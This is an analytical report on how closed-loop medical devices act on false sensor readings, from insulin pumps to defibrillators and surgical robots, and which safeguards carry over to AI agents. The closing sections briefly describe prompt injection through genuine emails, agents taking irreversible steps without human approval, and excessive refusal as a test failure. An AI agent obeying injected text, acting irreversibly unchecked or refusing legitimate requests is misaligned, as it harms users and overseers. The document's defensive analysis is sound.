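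GlucOS assumes that nobody has tampered with the sensor. It limits the untrusted algorithm's dose relative to the trusted algorithm's dose, which a false reading also changes. In the opening example, where the sensor reads 210 mg/dL and true glucose is 150, a trusted algorithm that used the simple formula would order 1.75 U. The untrusted algorithm could then add up to three hours of basal insulin. The check on falling glucose would not help if the sensor were stuck at 210, because the readings would not fall.

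### The limit of a single sensor

Suppose a person's glucose readings climb from 120 to 200 mg/dL in an hour with no meal entered. If they need 1 U of insulin for every 10 g of carbohydrate and have a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit, a 20 g snack would explain the rise, but so would a sensor that drifted upward while true glucose stayed at 120 mg/dL.

The controller has the same readings and pump history in both cases, so it must respond the same way, raising an alarm in both or in neither. A larger neural network or more training data cannot change this, because the controller's input does not contain the information that separates the two cases. If the controller treats the rise as real, it may give 2 U, which is right for the person who ate but would take the other person down to 40 mg/dL. If it treats the rise as a fault, it leaves the person who ate at 200 mg/dL.

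Software can still estimate which explanation is more likely. People eat unannounced snacks far more often than sensors drift in a way that looks like a snack, so assuming a meal is nearly always correct. An accurate program will therefore also accept the rare false series. Announcing every meal would help, since an unexplained rise would then be more suspicious. But a false rise that followed an announced meal would be even harder to notice, because the software would already be forecasting a rise in glucose.

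Software can detect some faults later, such as when a stuck sensor's readings don't fall after insulin. But a model that forecasts changes in glucose cannot detect a constant error, because the error shifts every reading by the same amount and leaves the changes between readings the same.

Recognizing a real but unannounced meal is also difficult. Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security of AI-Enabled Human-Centric*, treated such meals as an example of people using a device in a way its designers did not plan for, and tried to detect them. They took recordings from five people in an AID trial who had eaten snacks without a bolus. They turned the relationship between glucose and insulin into images and trained a separate image classifier for each person to distinguish the period around a snack from a later period without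 food.

The classifiers were right 60% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures may be too high, because the researchers made nearly 30 images from each of only 55 snacks, and images from the same snack may have been in both the training and the test data. The study did not include false readings, but a controller that often can't tell whether someone has eaten can't reliably rule out food as the cause of a rise in glucose.

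### What another source of evidence adds

Getting past this limit requires information that does not come from the same sensor. A fingerstick is the simplest choice, because it uses a different device and a blood sample. In the example above, a result of 120 or 200 would settle the question at once. A fingerstick is less decisive when glucose is changing quickly, because the fluid under the skin lags blood by 5 to 15 minutes. If glucose is moving by 3 mg/dL a minute, a correct sensor can differ from a correct fingerstick by 15 to 45 mg/dL.

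Fingersticks also require a person who is awake and willing. They work poorly as a continuous check but well as a response to a detector's alarm, which is roughly how Medtronic's SmartGuard uses them. A detector whose alarms are false nine times out of ten can still be useful if it asks for a fingerstick only a few times a year.

A second CGM could check the first one all night. If a fault affects one sensor in 1,000 and occurs independently in each, both of a person's sensors would have it in only one pair in a million. But faults may not be independent. Two sensors could be wrong in the same direction if they come from the same faulty production lot, are both under pressure, or are exposed to the same interfering drug. Zhou and colleagues object to duplicate parts in general because they add complexity and can share the same weaknesses. Sensors from different manufacturers would share fewer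 faults, but they disagree more in normal use because they are calibrated differently.

Ordinary error would also cause false alarms. Suppose two sensors each have an average error of 9%, like the Yuwell CT3, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. At a true glucose of 150 mg/dL, their readings would differ by more than 60 mg/dL about 1.3% of the time, or nearly four times a day. Waiting for the disagreement to last half an hour would remove many of these alarms but slow the response. The disagreement also doesn't show which sensor is wrong. To handle that, the controller would need a third sensor, a fingerstick, or a rule such as dosing from the lower reading, which protects against overdose but would give too little insulin whenever the lower reading was false.

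Checks that use other signals from the body are less developed. Panda and colleagues, whose work Niu and Lam describe, compared glucose readings with intervals in the heart's electrical signal from a wearable sensor. The two are related, but how closely varies between people and with their condition, which makes it hard to set a threshold. A motion sensor might be more practical for the narrower purpose of identifying exercise, which explained all the long episodes that GlucOS flagged in the week its researchers reviewed.

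Herrero and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on CGM recordings from 226 adults to recognize whether a stretch of data came from a particular person, and the classifiers were right about 87% of the time. Such a classifier could reveal that a controller was receiving somebody else's readings. But the method needed 15 days of data, which is longer than most sensors last, so it is far too slow to prevent a wrong dose.

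Of these remedies, only dose limits work without detecting false readings. The GlucOS limit still changes with a false reading, because its trusted algorithm uses the same sensor. A fixed cap on insulin on board, like the one in OpenAPS, stays the same whatever the reading, but it also restricts insulin after a real meal.

An imperfect detector can reduce that drawback. When a reading looks doubtful, the controller could tighten its dose limit rather than shut off insulin, then allow larger doses once the doubt clears. A false alarm would then leave someone with slightly high glucose for an hour, and the ordinary cap would still limit the dose if the detector missed a fault. OpenAPS does a simple version of this when glucose jumps suddenly.

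## How do other medical devices that act on their own sensors handle bad signals?

Defibrillators, oxygen controllers, anesthesia systems and brain stimulators can also act on a wrong reading. Their makers use many of the same safeguards as insulin systems, such as signal checks, output limits and fallback modes, but the right response to a doubtful signal varies widely between devices. An insulin pump can run at a basal rate for hours, while a defibrillator must either shock or hold back within seconds when the patient may be dying. The best-tested safeguard is programming defibrillators to wait longer before treating, or to treat only the fastest rhythms, which cut unnecessary treatment by about three quarters in a large trial.

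### The FDA's advice on closed-loop devices

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the body and automatically adjust a treatment in response. Its examples include anesthesia machines, ventilators, insulin systems, pumps that control blood pressure, and machines that warm or cool a patient. The guidance is final but not binding. "Should" means that the agency recommends an approach, and a manufacturer can take another one that satisfies the law. Insulin controllers also have their own special controls, which are binding.

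The FDA defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. A false reading that looks normal therefore never triggers the fallback.

Two of the other definitions concern the device's users. Automation bias is the tendency to believe information from automated technology without verifying it, as when a nurse accepts a ventilator's false oxygen reading despite the patient's blue lips. Complacency is monitoring the technology less often or less carefully because it seems reliable, as when a nurse stops looking at the patient. The FDA also warns that users can lose track of the patient's condition, or lose the skill to take over, when a machine makes most of the decisions.

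A sensor good enough for a bedside monitor may not be good enough for a controller. The FDA asks manufacturers to examine the sensor's accuracy across the range of use, its delay, its drift over time and how it performs in the patients who will use it. They should decide how the controller will respond to missing data or a poor signal, and it may need to switch to a backup sensor or a fallback mode. If they use a sensor already on the market, they should check its recalls and injury reports.

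The FDA's advice on fallback is mostly about handing control to a person. If a sensor disconnects, for example, a drug pump could continue at a preset rate and alert the user. The FDA recommends showing how much drug the patient has received, the recent vital signs, the reason for the switch and how to fix the problem. Before automation resumes, the device should prompt the user for any treatment given in the meantime. The Omnipod 5 falls short of this last recommendation because it cannot track injected insulin.

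The FDA also suggests limiting the treatment itself, including the total delivered and the part that has not yet taken effect. In insulin systems, these correspond to the limits on basal rate and insulin on board.

The FDA recommends testing with simulated sensor noise, lost signals, failed pumps and changes in the patient's response. Manufacturers can connect the real device to a computer model of a patient, but they should check the model against data not used to build it. If the instructions rely on the user to notice a dangerous condition and step in, the manufacturer should show by testing that users can do so. This would be a demanding standard for insulin systems, which rely on users to suspect a false reading.

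Training should include practice with failures. The FDA suggests letting trainees experience complacency, automation bias and failed alerts in simulation, so that they learn to question the device. A hospital can arrange this training for an anesthetist more easily than a clinic can for a parent learning to use an insulin pump.

The guidance sets no numerical limits on sensor error and no required rate of fault detection, and it leaves the design of clinical studies to other documents and discussions with the agency. It applies only in part to implants such as pacemakers and brain stimulators, which may need further safeguards because they stay in the body for years. Evidence on how well particular safeguards work comes from trials of individual devices.

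### Defibrillators that shock without need

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. It senses electrical signals through a wire (a lead) inside the heart and measures the interval between beats. In one common setting, it detects a dangerous rhythm when 18 of the last 24 intervals are shorter than a set length, often 320 milliseconds, or 188 beats a minute. It can then try to end the rhythm with a burst of rapid pacing or a painful shock.

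ICDs give unnecessary treatment for two main reasons. The first is that the ICD correctly measures a fast heartbeat but misclassifies the rhythm, which comes from exercise or from a disturbance in the heart's upper chambers that isn't immediately dangerous. The second is that the ICD counts noise from a broken lead or nearby electrical equipment as heartbeats. If the noise produces a false beat every 150 milliseconds, 18 of them take only 2.7 seconds.

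Implantable defibrillators give inappropriate shocks more often because they misjudge a heart rhythm than because they sense it incorrectly. Daubert, Zareba and colleagues (2008), in *Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shocks in MADIT II*, traced 80% of inappropriate shock episodes to fast rhythms from the upper chambers of the heart and 20% to abnormal sensing, which includes noise.

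In the early studies, a high share of patients received at least one inappropriate shock. Besides Daubert and colleagues, the table draws on Poole, Johnson and colleagues (2008), *Prognostic Importance of Defibrillator Shocks in Patients with Heart Failure*, and van Rees, Borleffs and colleagues (2011), *Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shocks*. The last row is from the PainFree SST trial (Auricchio and colleagues, 2015), which tested newer detection software.

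| Study | Patients with an ICD | Share with an inappropriate shock | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daubert and colleagues | 719 | 11.5% | about 20 months |
| Poole and colleagues | 811 | 17% | about 46 months |
| van Rees and colleagues | 1,544 | 7%, 13% and 18% | 1, 3 and 5 years |
| PainFree SST | about 2,800 | 1.5% to 2.5%, depending on the type of ICD | 1 year |

The fall from 7% to about 2% in the first year is large, but the studies differed in their patients as well as their devices. A randomized trial gives a better estimate of the effect of programming alone.

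In *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming* (2012), Moss and colleagues randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three defibrillator settings. The conventional setting treated rhythms of 170 to 199 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds, and rhythms of 200 or more after one second. The high-rate setting treated only rhythms of 200 or more, after 2.5 seconds. The delayed setting waited 60 seconds at 170 to 199, 12 seconds at 200 to 249, and 2.5 seconds at 250 or more.

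Over an average of 1.4 years, 20% of patients on the conventional setting received inappropriate treatment, compared with 4% on the high-rate setting and 5% on the delayed one. Most of these treatments were pacing rather than shocks. Deaths also fell, from 6.6% of patients (34 deaths) on the conventional setting to 3.2% (16) on the high-rate setting and 4.3% (21) on the delayed one. Only the reduction on the high-rate setting was statistically significant, and with so few deaths the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, the result is strong evidence that a lifesaving device should not always act as early as it can.

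Waiting helps because many fast rhythms stop on their own. But if the rhythm is ventricular fibrillation, waiting delays a shock the person needs, and the chance of surviving falls by roughly 7% to 10% for each minute without one. At that rate, waiting 12 seconds instead of one would lower the chance by less than two percentage points. A person might faint in those extra seconds, but Moss and colleagues found no significant increase in fainting.

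The new settings protect much less against noise from a broken lead. A false beat every 150 milliseconds looks like 400 beats a minute, which falls in the fastest zone, where even the delayed setting waits only 2.5 seconds before treating. Some of Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads fractured, and the noise caused repeated shocks in people whose hearts were beating normally. Medtronic withdrew the leads in 2007, after about 268,000 had been implanted worldwide.

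Removing a lead from the heart is risky, so instead of replacing the leads, Medtronic wrote software that clinics could install on patients' existing ICDs. The software looks for signs of fracture, such as a sudden change in the lead's electrical resistance or a run of intervals too short to be real heartbeats. When enough signs appear, the ICD sounds a tone and begins to require 30 short intervals out of 40 before it treats. Swerdlow, Gunderson and colleagues (2008) tested the method on past cases in *Downloadable Algorithm to Reduce Inappropriate Shocks*. The method would have given at least three days' warning of inappropriate shocks in about three quarters of patients, compared with just over half for monitoring resistance alone.

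When the ICD in this design detects a possible sensor fault, it becomes harder to trigger but stays on, much like an insulin controller that lowers its dose limit. The ICD's warning is also easier to act on than most CGM alarms, because a lead fracture is permanent and a clinic can confirm it. A clinician can then turn off the shocks and keep the patient under observation until a surgeon replaces the lead.

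Many ICDs can also check a second signal. Some have another lead in the upper chamber, which helps show where a fast rhythm began. Others compare the signal at the tip of the lead with one measured across a larger part of the chest. If the tip signal shows 400 beats a minute and the wider one shows 70, the fast signal is probably noise, and the ICD can withhold the shock. The second signal often comes from the same lead, so a bad enough fracture could corrupt both.

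### Oxygen controllers and the errors of pulse oximeters

Some ventilators and other oxygen devices adjust the oxygen a patient breathes to keep blood oxygen in a target range. They usually rely on a pulse oximeter, which shines red and infrared light through a finger, toe or ear to estimate the share of hemoglobin carrying oxygen. This estimate is SpO2, and the true value in arterial blood is SaO2. The FDA uses SpO2 and SaO2 as its main example of a controller that measures one quantity to control another. Continuous blood sampling may not be possible in newborns, so the manufacturer should find out how closely SpO2 tracks SaO2 in every group of patients the device will treat.

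Pulse oximeters miss low blood oxygen more often in Black patients than in White patients. In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes in American hospital patients. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, which most doctors would consider acceptable, the true value was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. Melanin absorbs some of the oximeter's light, and manufacturers have calibrated the devices largely on people with lighter skin.

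An automated oxygen controller would give too little oxygen if its oximeter always read too high. If a patient's oximeter reads four points too high and the target is 94%, the controller would lower the oxygen until the screen shows 94%, when the true value is 90%. A constant bias in a CGM causes the same kind of error in automated insulin dosing. Sjoding and colleagues studied oximeters, not controllers, so their figures show the size of the hazard but not how many patients automation has harmed.

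Giving everyone extra oxygen would be an unsafe correction, especially for premature babies. *Association Between Oxygen Saturation Targeting and Death or Disability in Extremely Preterm Infants* (Askie, Darlow and colleagues, 2018) pooled five trials. Among babies with an oxygen saturation target of 85% to 89%, 19.9% died, compared with 17.1% of those with a target of 91% to 95%. But doctors treated 14.9% of the babies in the higher range for an eye disease that can cause blindness, compared with 10.9% in the lower range. The centers of these ranges are six points apart, so an oximeter error of three points could move a baby halfway from one to the other.

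Automated oxygen control keeps the oximeter reading in range more of the time. In *Multicenter Crossover Study of Automated Control of Inspired Oxygen in Ventilated Preterm Infants* (2011), Claure, Bancalari and colleagues gave 32 infants a day of automatic control and a day of manual control by nurses. Readings were in range 40% of the time with automatic control and 32% with manual control. Both figures come from the oximeter, so a controller that followed a biased oximeter would score just as well.

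Movement, cold hands, poor circulation and a loose probe can also corrupt or interrupt the signal. These faults are easier to catch than a constant bias because the pulse in the signal weakens or disappears. A controller can then keep oxygen delivery steady or switch to a level the clinician has chosen, and alert a nurse. A fixed limit also helps, such as the FDA's example of a combined oxygen and anesthesia machine that should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, the share in ordinary air. That minimum would still not be enough for someone with failing lungs.

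A controller that works well can hide a patient's decline. Suppose a patient's lungs are failing and the controller raises the oxygen it delivers from 30% to 60% to compensate. The blood-oxygen reading stays at 94%, so the low-oxygen alarm stays silent, although a nurse adjusting the oxygen by hand would have noticed the growing need. The FDA therefore recommends that devices show current and past amounts of treatment, with alarms where necessary, and warn users when the device nears its limits. The Omnipod 5 similarly sounds an alarm after a long period at maximum insulin delivery.

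Correcting skin-color bias in pulse oximeters requires a better sensor or a blood test, because the error differs between patients and a controller cannot detect it. In January 2025 the FDA proposed that manufacturers test pulse oximeters for medical use on at least 150 people with a range of skin colors. Its 2013 guidance had asked for at least ten people, two of them with dark skin. A nurse can check the oximeter against an arterial blood sample and change the oxygen target, as a person with diabetes can check a glucose sensor with a fingerstick.

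Both remedies need staff, and one purpose of automation is to reduce the number required. Agler, an FDA official, points out in the presentation *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (2026) that closed-loop ventilation could let caregivers look after more patients in a pandemic. But each patient would then get less of the attention that catches a bad oximeter reading.

### Anesthesia when the brain signal is misleading

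Closed-loop anesthesia systems adjust the flow of an anesthetic drug, often propofol, based on signals from electrodes on the forehead. A monitor converts the brain's electrical activity into a number such as the bispectral index (BIS), which runs from 0 to 100. Anesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. The FDA's list of things that can distort such measurements includes movement, drugs that relax muscles or raise blood pressure, and the electric tools surgeons use to cut tissue and seal blood vessels.

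Muscle activity in the forehead can raise the bispectral index, which could lead a controller to give too much drug and lower the patient's blood pressure. A falsely low index can be worse, because the controller could give too little drug, and a paralyzed patient who woke during surgery could not move to warn anyone. In *Response of bispectral index to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers* (2015), Schuller, Newell and colleagues gave ten volunteers muscle-paralyzing drugs and no anesthetic. The index fell as low as 44 while the volunteers were fully awake. A controller with a target of 50 would have treated 44 as a sign of slightly too much anesthetic and reduced the dose.

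Closed-loop systems nevertheless do well on the measure they control. In *Titration of Propofol for Anesthetic Induction and Maintenance Guided by the Bispectral Index*, Liu, Chazot and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned surgical patients to automatic or manual control. The index was between 40 and 60 89% of the time with automatic control and 70% of the time with manual control. The trial is good evidence of steadier control, but awareness during surgery is far too rare for a trial of this size to measure.

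The anesthetist is the main safeguard. When a surgical tool interferes with the signal, a controller can ignore the signal and keep the infusion at its last rate. This is reasonable for a minute or two, but less so if the surgeon makes a new cut and the patient needs more drug. The anesthetist can judge that need from blood pressure, heart rate and the progress of the operation, none of which depends on the forehead electrodes.

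Adding automation can remove some of these independent clues. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider how two controllers on one patient affect each other, such as one for anesthetic depth and one for blood pressure. If muscle activity makes the depth index read too high, the anesthetic controller gives more drug, which lowers blood pressure, and the other controller raises it again with a second drug. The anesthetist would see normal values on both screens, and only the rising infusion rates would show that the patient was receiving too much of both drugs.

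Combining signals can also make a system safer. Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson sedation system that the FDA approved in 2013, monitored oxygen, breathing and heart activity, and regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. It could reduce or stop propofol when these signals suggested too much sedation. A patient's failure to respond is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the same electrodes as the other measurements. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the system in 2016 after poor sales, so there is little experience with it in routine use.

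### Brain stimulation that adapts to the patient

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from wires in the brain, powered by a device in the chest. For decades the pulses had a constant strength. Adaptive systems also sense the brain's electrical rhythms through the same wires and adjust the strength as signs of the disease rise and fall. The FDA approved Medtronic's version in February 2025. It tracks brain waves of roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second, which tend to strengthen when a patient is stiff and slow.

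These waves measure about a millionth of a volt, while the stimulation is several volts, so the device must detect a signal about a million times weaker than its own output. Filtering and careful placement of the sensing contacts remove most of the interference. Movement can also disturb the recording, as can the heart's electrical activity, more often when the device sits on the left side of the chest. If the device mistakes interference for a sign of stiffness, it may stimulate too strongly and cause involuntary movements. If interference hides a real sign, the patient may become stiff.

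The clinician protects against both errors by setting an upper and a lower limit on the stimulation. If the limits are 2 and 3 milliamps, even a completely false signal can only move the stimulation within a range the clinician has already judged acceptable. An insulin system could not use limits this tight, because a person's insulin needs can rise many times over after a meal. If sensing proves unreliable, the clinician can return to constant stimulation, which is a long-established treatment.

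In *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues studied people who were already doing well on constant stimulation. Within a margin the researchers had set in advance, 91% of participants in one adaptive mode and 79% in the other had about as much good time each day as before. The trial shows that most such patients tolerate adaptive stimulation. The researchers did not deliberately corrupt the signal, so the trial cannot show how much of the protection came from the limits and how much from clean recordings. It also started with patients in whom clinicians had found a usable brain signal, which not everyone has.

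### Why the same fault calls for different fallbacks

These devices differ from insulin systems mainly in how much time there is to respond, who is nearby, what happens if the device does nothing, and whether a second signal is available to check the first.

| Device | Time before an error does serious harm | Clinician present? | Is doing nothing safe? | Second signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin system | under an hour to several hours | no | basal insulin usually is, no insulin is not | fingerstick, if someone takes one |
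| Defibrillator | seconds to minutes | rarely | yes in a normal rhythm, fatal in fibrillation | often built in |
| Oxygen controller | minutes, or days for a small bias | usually, but shared between patients | holding the last level is, for a short time | blood sample |
| Anesthesia controller | minutes | yes, throughout | holding the last rate is, for a short time | blood pressure, heart rate, breathing |
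| Adaptive brain stimulator | minutes to hours, rarely dangerous | no | constant stimulation is | the patient's own symptoms |

A device that has to decide now should act when the probability that the signal is real exceeds C ÷ (C + M), where C is the harm from acting wrongly and M is the harm from failing to act when needed. If missing a real ventricular fibrillation is 100 times as bad as an unneeded shock, a defibrillator should shock when the probability is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. For an insulin correction, a severe low from a false reading might be ten times as bad as a few more hours of high glucose. The controller should then give the full correction only if the probability that the reading is real is above about 91%.

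High glucose readings are usually real, so most of them would pass even the stricter test. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting, which is often better than either choice. A defibrillator can record dozens more heartbeats in ten seconds, and many harmless rhythms end in that time. An insulin controller gets only one to three new readings in ten minutes, but it can give part of the dose while it waits. A defibrillator can't give part of a shock, although it can often try painless pacing first.

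A nearby clinician helps guard against a bad signal only if they have information the device lacks. An anesthetist with several independent measurements can overrule a false brain signal, but a nurse who sees only the oximeter's number has no better evidence than the controller. A person with diabetes could check the sensor's reading with a fingerstick, but nothing on the screen suggests taking one.

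### Robots that act on what they see

The FDA is now considering devices that move instruments, as well as those that deliver drugs or electricity. It has authorized more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. A surgeon controls the movements of most of them, but some already act on their own in small ways. Agler describes Moon Surgical's Maestro, which uses machine learning to find surgical instruments in a camera image and moves the camera to keep a chosen instrument centered. A Covidien product only marks on the screen where an instrument left the view.

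If Maestro mistakes one instrument for another, the camera moves the wrong way and the surgeon sees the mistake at once. The same error in a robot that cuts would be much harder to recover from. Agler warns that an autonomous device may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it, and may fail to adapt to unusual anatomy or an unexpected change in the patient. The proposed mitigations are mostly tests in the laboratory, in animals, in patients and with users. Adding autonomy could also move a device from the ordinary Class II review to the full approval process for high-risk devices, whereas insulin controllers moved in the opposite direction, into Class II.

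In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on robotic surgery. The 50-page document covers delay, control of instrument position, the surgeon's view, wireless links, cybersecurity and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). It excludes autonomous robots and those that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a blog post from Medmarc, an insurer of device companies. The FDA notes only that some of the recommendations may be relevant to them.

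The closed-loop guidance covers devices that control something in the body, such as oxygen or blood pressure, using a sensor that measures it, so it does not apply to a robot that follows the edge of a tumor in a camera image. The guidance's principles would still be useful for such a robot. A manufacturer could test it with a smoky or blocked camera, limit how far and how fast it may move without a fresh image, and show that a surgeon can take over in time.

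The FDA followed the draft with a discussion paper in November and a public workshop on December 2 and 3. Its *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) describes the workshop's purpose as learning from users' experience and supporting the evaluation of benefits and risks. Medmarc lists terminology, technical considerations and future policy among the planned topics, so the FDA is still agreeing on terms. Surgical robots are also among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

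Fallback will probably be the hardest part to write. Stopping may be right for a camera arm that loses its view, but it is dangerous for a robot treating a stroke from inside the blood vessels. ARPA-H, a US government research agency, is offering up to $175.3 million over five years for projects that include autonomous robots for this treatment. If the imaging failed partway through, a robot that stopped would leave the artery blocked while brain tissue died, and one that continued could tear the vessel. The safest fallback is a surgeon who can take over immediately, but these robots would be most valuable in hospitals that don't have one.

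## Which of these safeguards carry over to AI systems that act on unverified data?

Limits on what a system may do carry over best to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. These limits work even when nobody has noticed the bad input. Approved sources and authentication carry over worst, because a genuine email from a known sender can contain text that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction, a problem that no insulin pump has. There is little direct evidence for either kind of system. Trials of insulin controllers that learn from data have been small and were not designed to test how the controllers handle bad readings, and most results on agents come from benchmarks.

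### Neural networks that choose insulin doses

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomized trials of insulin systems that learn from data or adapt to it. The trials found no increase in severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis, but they were small and short, so they could easily have missed rare harms.

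Researchers at the University of Virginia have tested neural networks as controllers in two such trials. The university's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes the first, in which 15 adults stayed at a hotel and spent 20 hours on a neural network and 20 hours on an advanced conventional controller. Time in range was 86% with the network and 87% with the conventional controller. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.9% and 1.8%, respectively, according to Al-Dhaleai and colleagues. The network needed only a sixth of the computing, which matters for a program that has to run on a small pump.

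The second trial, *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), gave six adults a week on a much smaller network and a week on their usual treatment. Time in range was 66.4% with the network and 63.3% without it. Time below 70 mg/dL was also higher with the network, at 1.6% versus 0.9%, or about 23 minutes a day instead of 13. With six people, either difference could be due to chance.

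The small network imitates a larger program. Rodrigues and colleagues report that 99% of its doses were within about 0.03 U of the larger program's, a difference that would change glucose by roughly 1 mg/dL at a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit. If the controller doses every five minutes, the other 1% comes to about three doses a day, and the review does not report how far off those were. To the extent that the network copies the larger program accurately, it also copies that program's response to a false reading.

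Reinforcement learning has mostly stayed in simulators. Tundra Space's registry entry *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* describes a 16-person trial due to finish in July 2025 but lists no results.

Some of the simulations include bad readings. In *Offline reinforcement learning for safer blood glucose control in people with type 1 diabetes* (2023), Emerson, Guy and McConville trained controllers on recorded data and tested them on 30 simulated patients. Time in range was 65.3%, compared with 61.6% for the best existing method, and the controllers coped with false lows caused by pressure on the sensor. But false lows are the milder error, and the simulations by Chang and colleagues described earlier show how badly a learned controller can respond to a false high.

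Many researchers therefore put a safety layer around the learned program. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) combines guidance before a dose with correction afterwards. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kwon, Lamp and Feng tested whether such layers are needed. They trained programs with eight methods meant to respect safety limits, then tried the programs on simulated patients not used in training. Programs that had kept to the limits in training often broke them on the new patients.

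Kwon and colleagues then added a "shield", a separate program that forecasts glucose for the most likely actions and reduces the probability of those that would lead to high or low glucose. Time in range improved by 13% to 14% for the stronger methods. But the shield blocks insulin completely only when glucose is below 60 mg/dL. The researchers turned the forecasts off between 60 and 80 mg/dL because small amounts of noise made the shield overreact, for instance by repeatedly recommending sugar.

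The study varied the patients but kept the readings accurate. Like the monitors described earlier, the shield relies on the same sensor as the program it checks, so it would probably do little against a falsely high reading.

In hospitals, a doctor can check a program's recommendations before they are carried out. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a five-day trial in China in which a machine-learning system recommended insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Time in range was 76.4% with the system and 73.6% when senior specialists set the doses, which was enough to show that the system was not much worse. The doctors adopted 98.9% of its recommendations, but the trial cannot show whether nearly all of them were good or the doctors had largely stopped checking. A simulation could distinguish these explanations by including some recommendations based on false glucose values and counting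 how many the doctors caught.

### A language model that talks but does not dose

None of the seven trials tested a large language model that worked out insulin doses by itself. The closest product to reach patients is UpDoc, an app that the FDA cleared in December 2025 to adjust insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes. Patients report their glucose, meals and symptoms by voice, chat or keypad, and the app tells them what dose to take. According to *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, an article by the law firm Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose, following a plan that the patient's doctor has defined.

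UpDoc calls its product the first cleared medical software with a patient-facing language model, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. But MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA's clearance documents describe a "Conversation Service" and do not mention a language model. UpDoc's claim and MedTech Dive's report may both be right if the FDA regulates the dose calculation and the language model only collects the numbers for it.

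This division protects the dose from errors in the model's reasoning but not from errors in recording what the patient says. If the patient said 115 and the app recorded 215, the algorithm would calculate correctly from the wrong number. The FDA's clearance summary (2025) describes several limits that would reduce the harm. By default, one adjustment can change the dose by at most 20%, and increases must be at least 3 to 10 days apart. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to get medical attention.

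Even with a 20% limit on each step, four wrong increases in a row would take a dose from 20 U to about 41 U, so the maximum dose that the doctor sets matters more than the step limit. The app also prompts the doctor to review repeated decreases, but the summary lists no such review for repeated increases, which a run of falsely high readings would cause.

UpDoc's maker did no clinical testing for the clearance and relied on tests of the software, its security and its ease of use. A 2023 randomized trial by Nayak, Vakili and colleagues provides some evidence for the general approach. In the trial, a voice assistant guided 16 people with type 2 diabetes through insulin adjustments for eight weeks. Thirteen of them reached their glucose goal, compared with four of the 16 who had ordinary care.

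The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* also sets conditions for later updates to UpDoc. The software must keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose, and glucose values imported from another device must match manually entered ones exactly. The second condition would catch copying errors but not a sensor that reads too high, because the wrong value would still be copied correctly.

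### The FDA's questions about generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use AI to produce new text, images or other content. The FDA says the paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices rates a function by what it does and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, gives some of the paper's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Advice on adjusting basal insulin rates counts as high risk even though it is "just information", and adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the rating. Functions that patients use directly may be rated as higher risk than those for doctors,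 because patients can't check the output.

The FDA suggests testing the finished device, not only the language model inside it, on up to ten kinds of ability, several of which concern bad inputs. Testers would try implausible values, prompt injection and long conversations that drift away from the device's purpose. For devices that act in several steps, they would check whether the device notices when one of its tools fails and whether it stops and waits for a person before doing something irreversible. Refusing too often or sending everyone to the emergency room would also count as a failure. The false blockage alarms on the Tandem Mobi pump show why it is sensible to test for excessive caution.

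Innolitics' account of the ten abilities mentions implausible values but not values that are plausible and false. The Abbott sensors that read too low show how much harm plausible errors can do. A test for such errors would need to include cases where the device should request a second measurement even though nothing in the data looks wrong.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, which would also make its clients' products cheaper to launch. Experience with insulin devices suggests caution, because complaint counts miss any injury that nobody connects to the device. The monitoring the FDA is considering would be better than counting complaints, since independent clinicians would review samples of real inputs and outputs. But they would still need an outside measurement to detect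 a false value that looks plausible.

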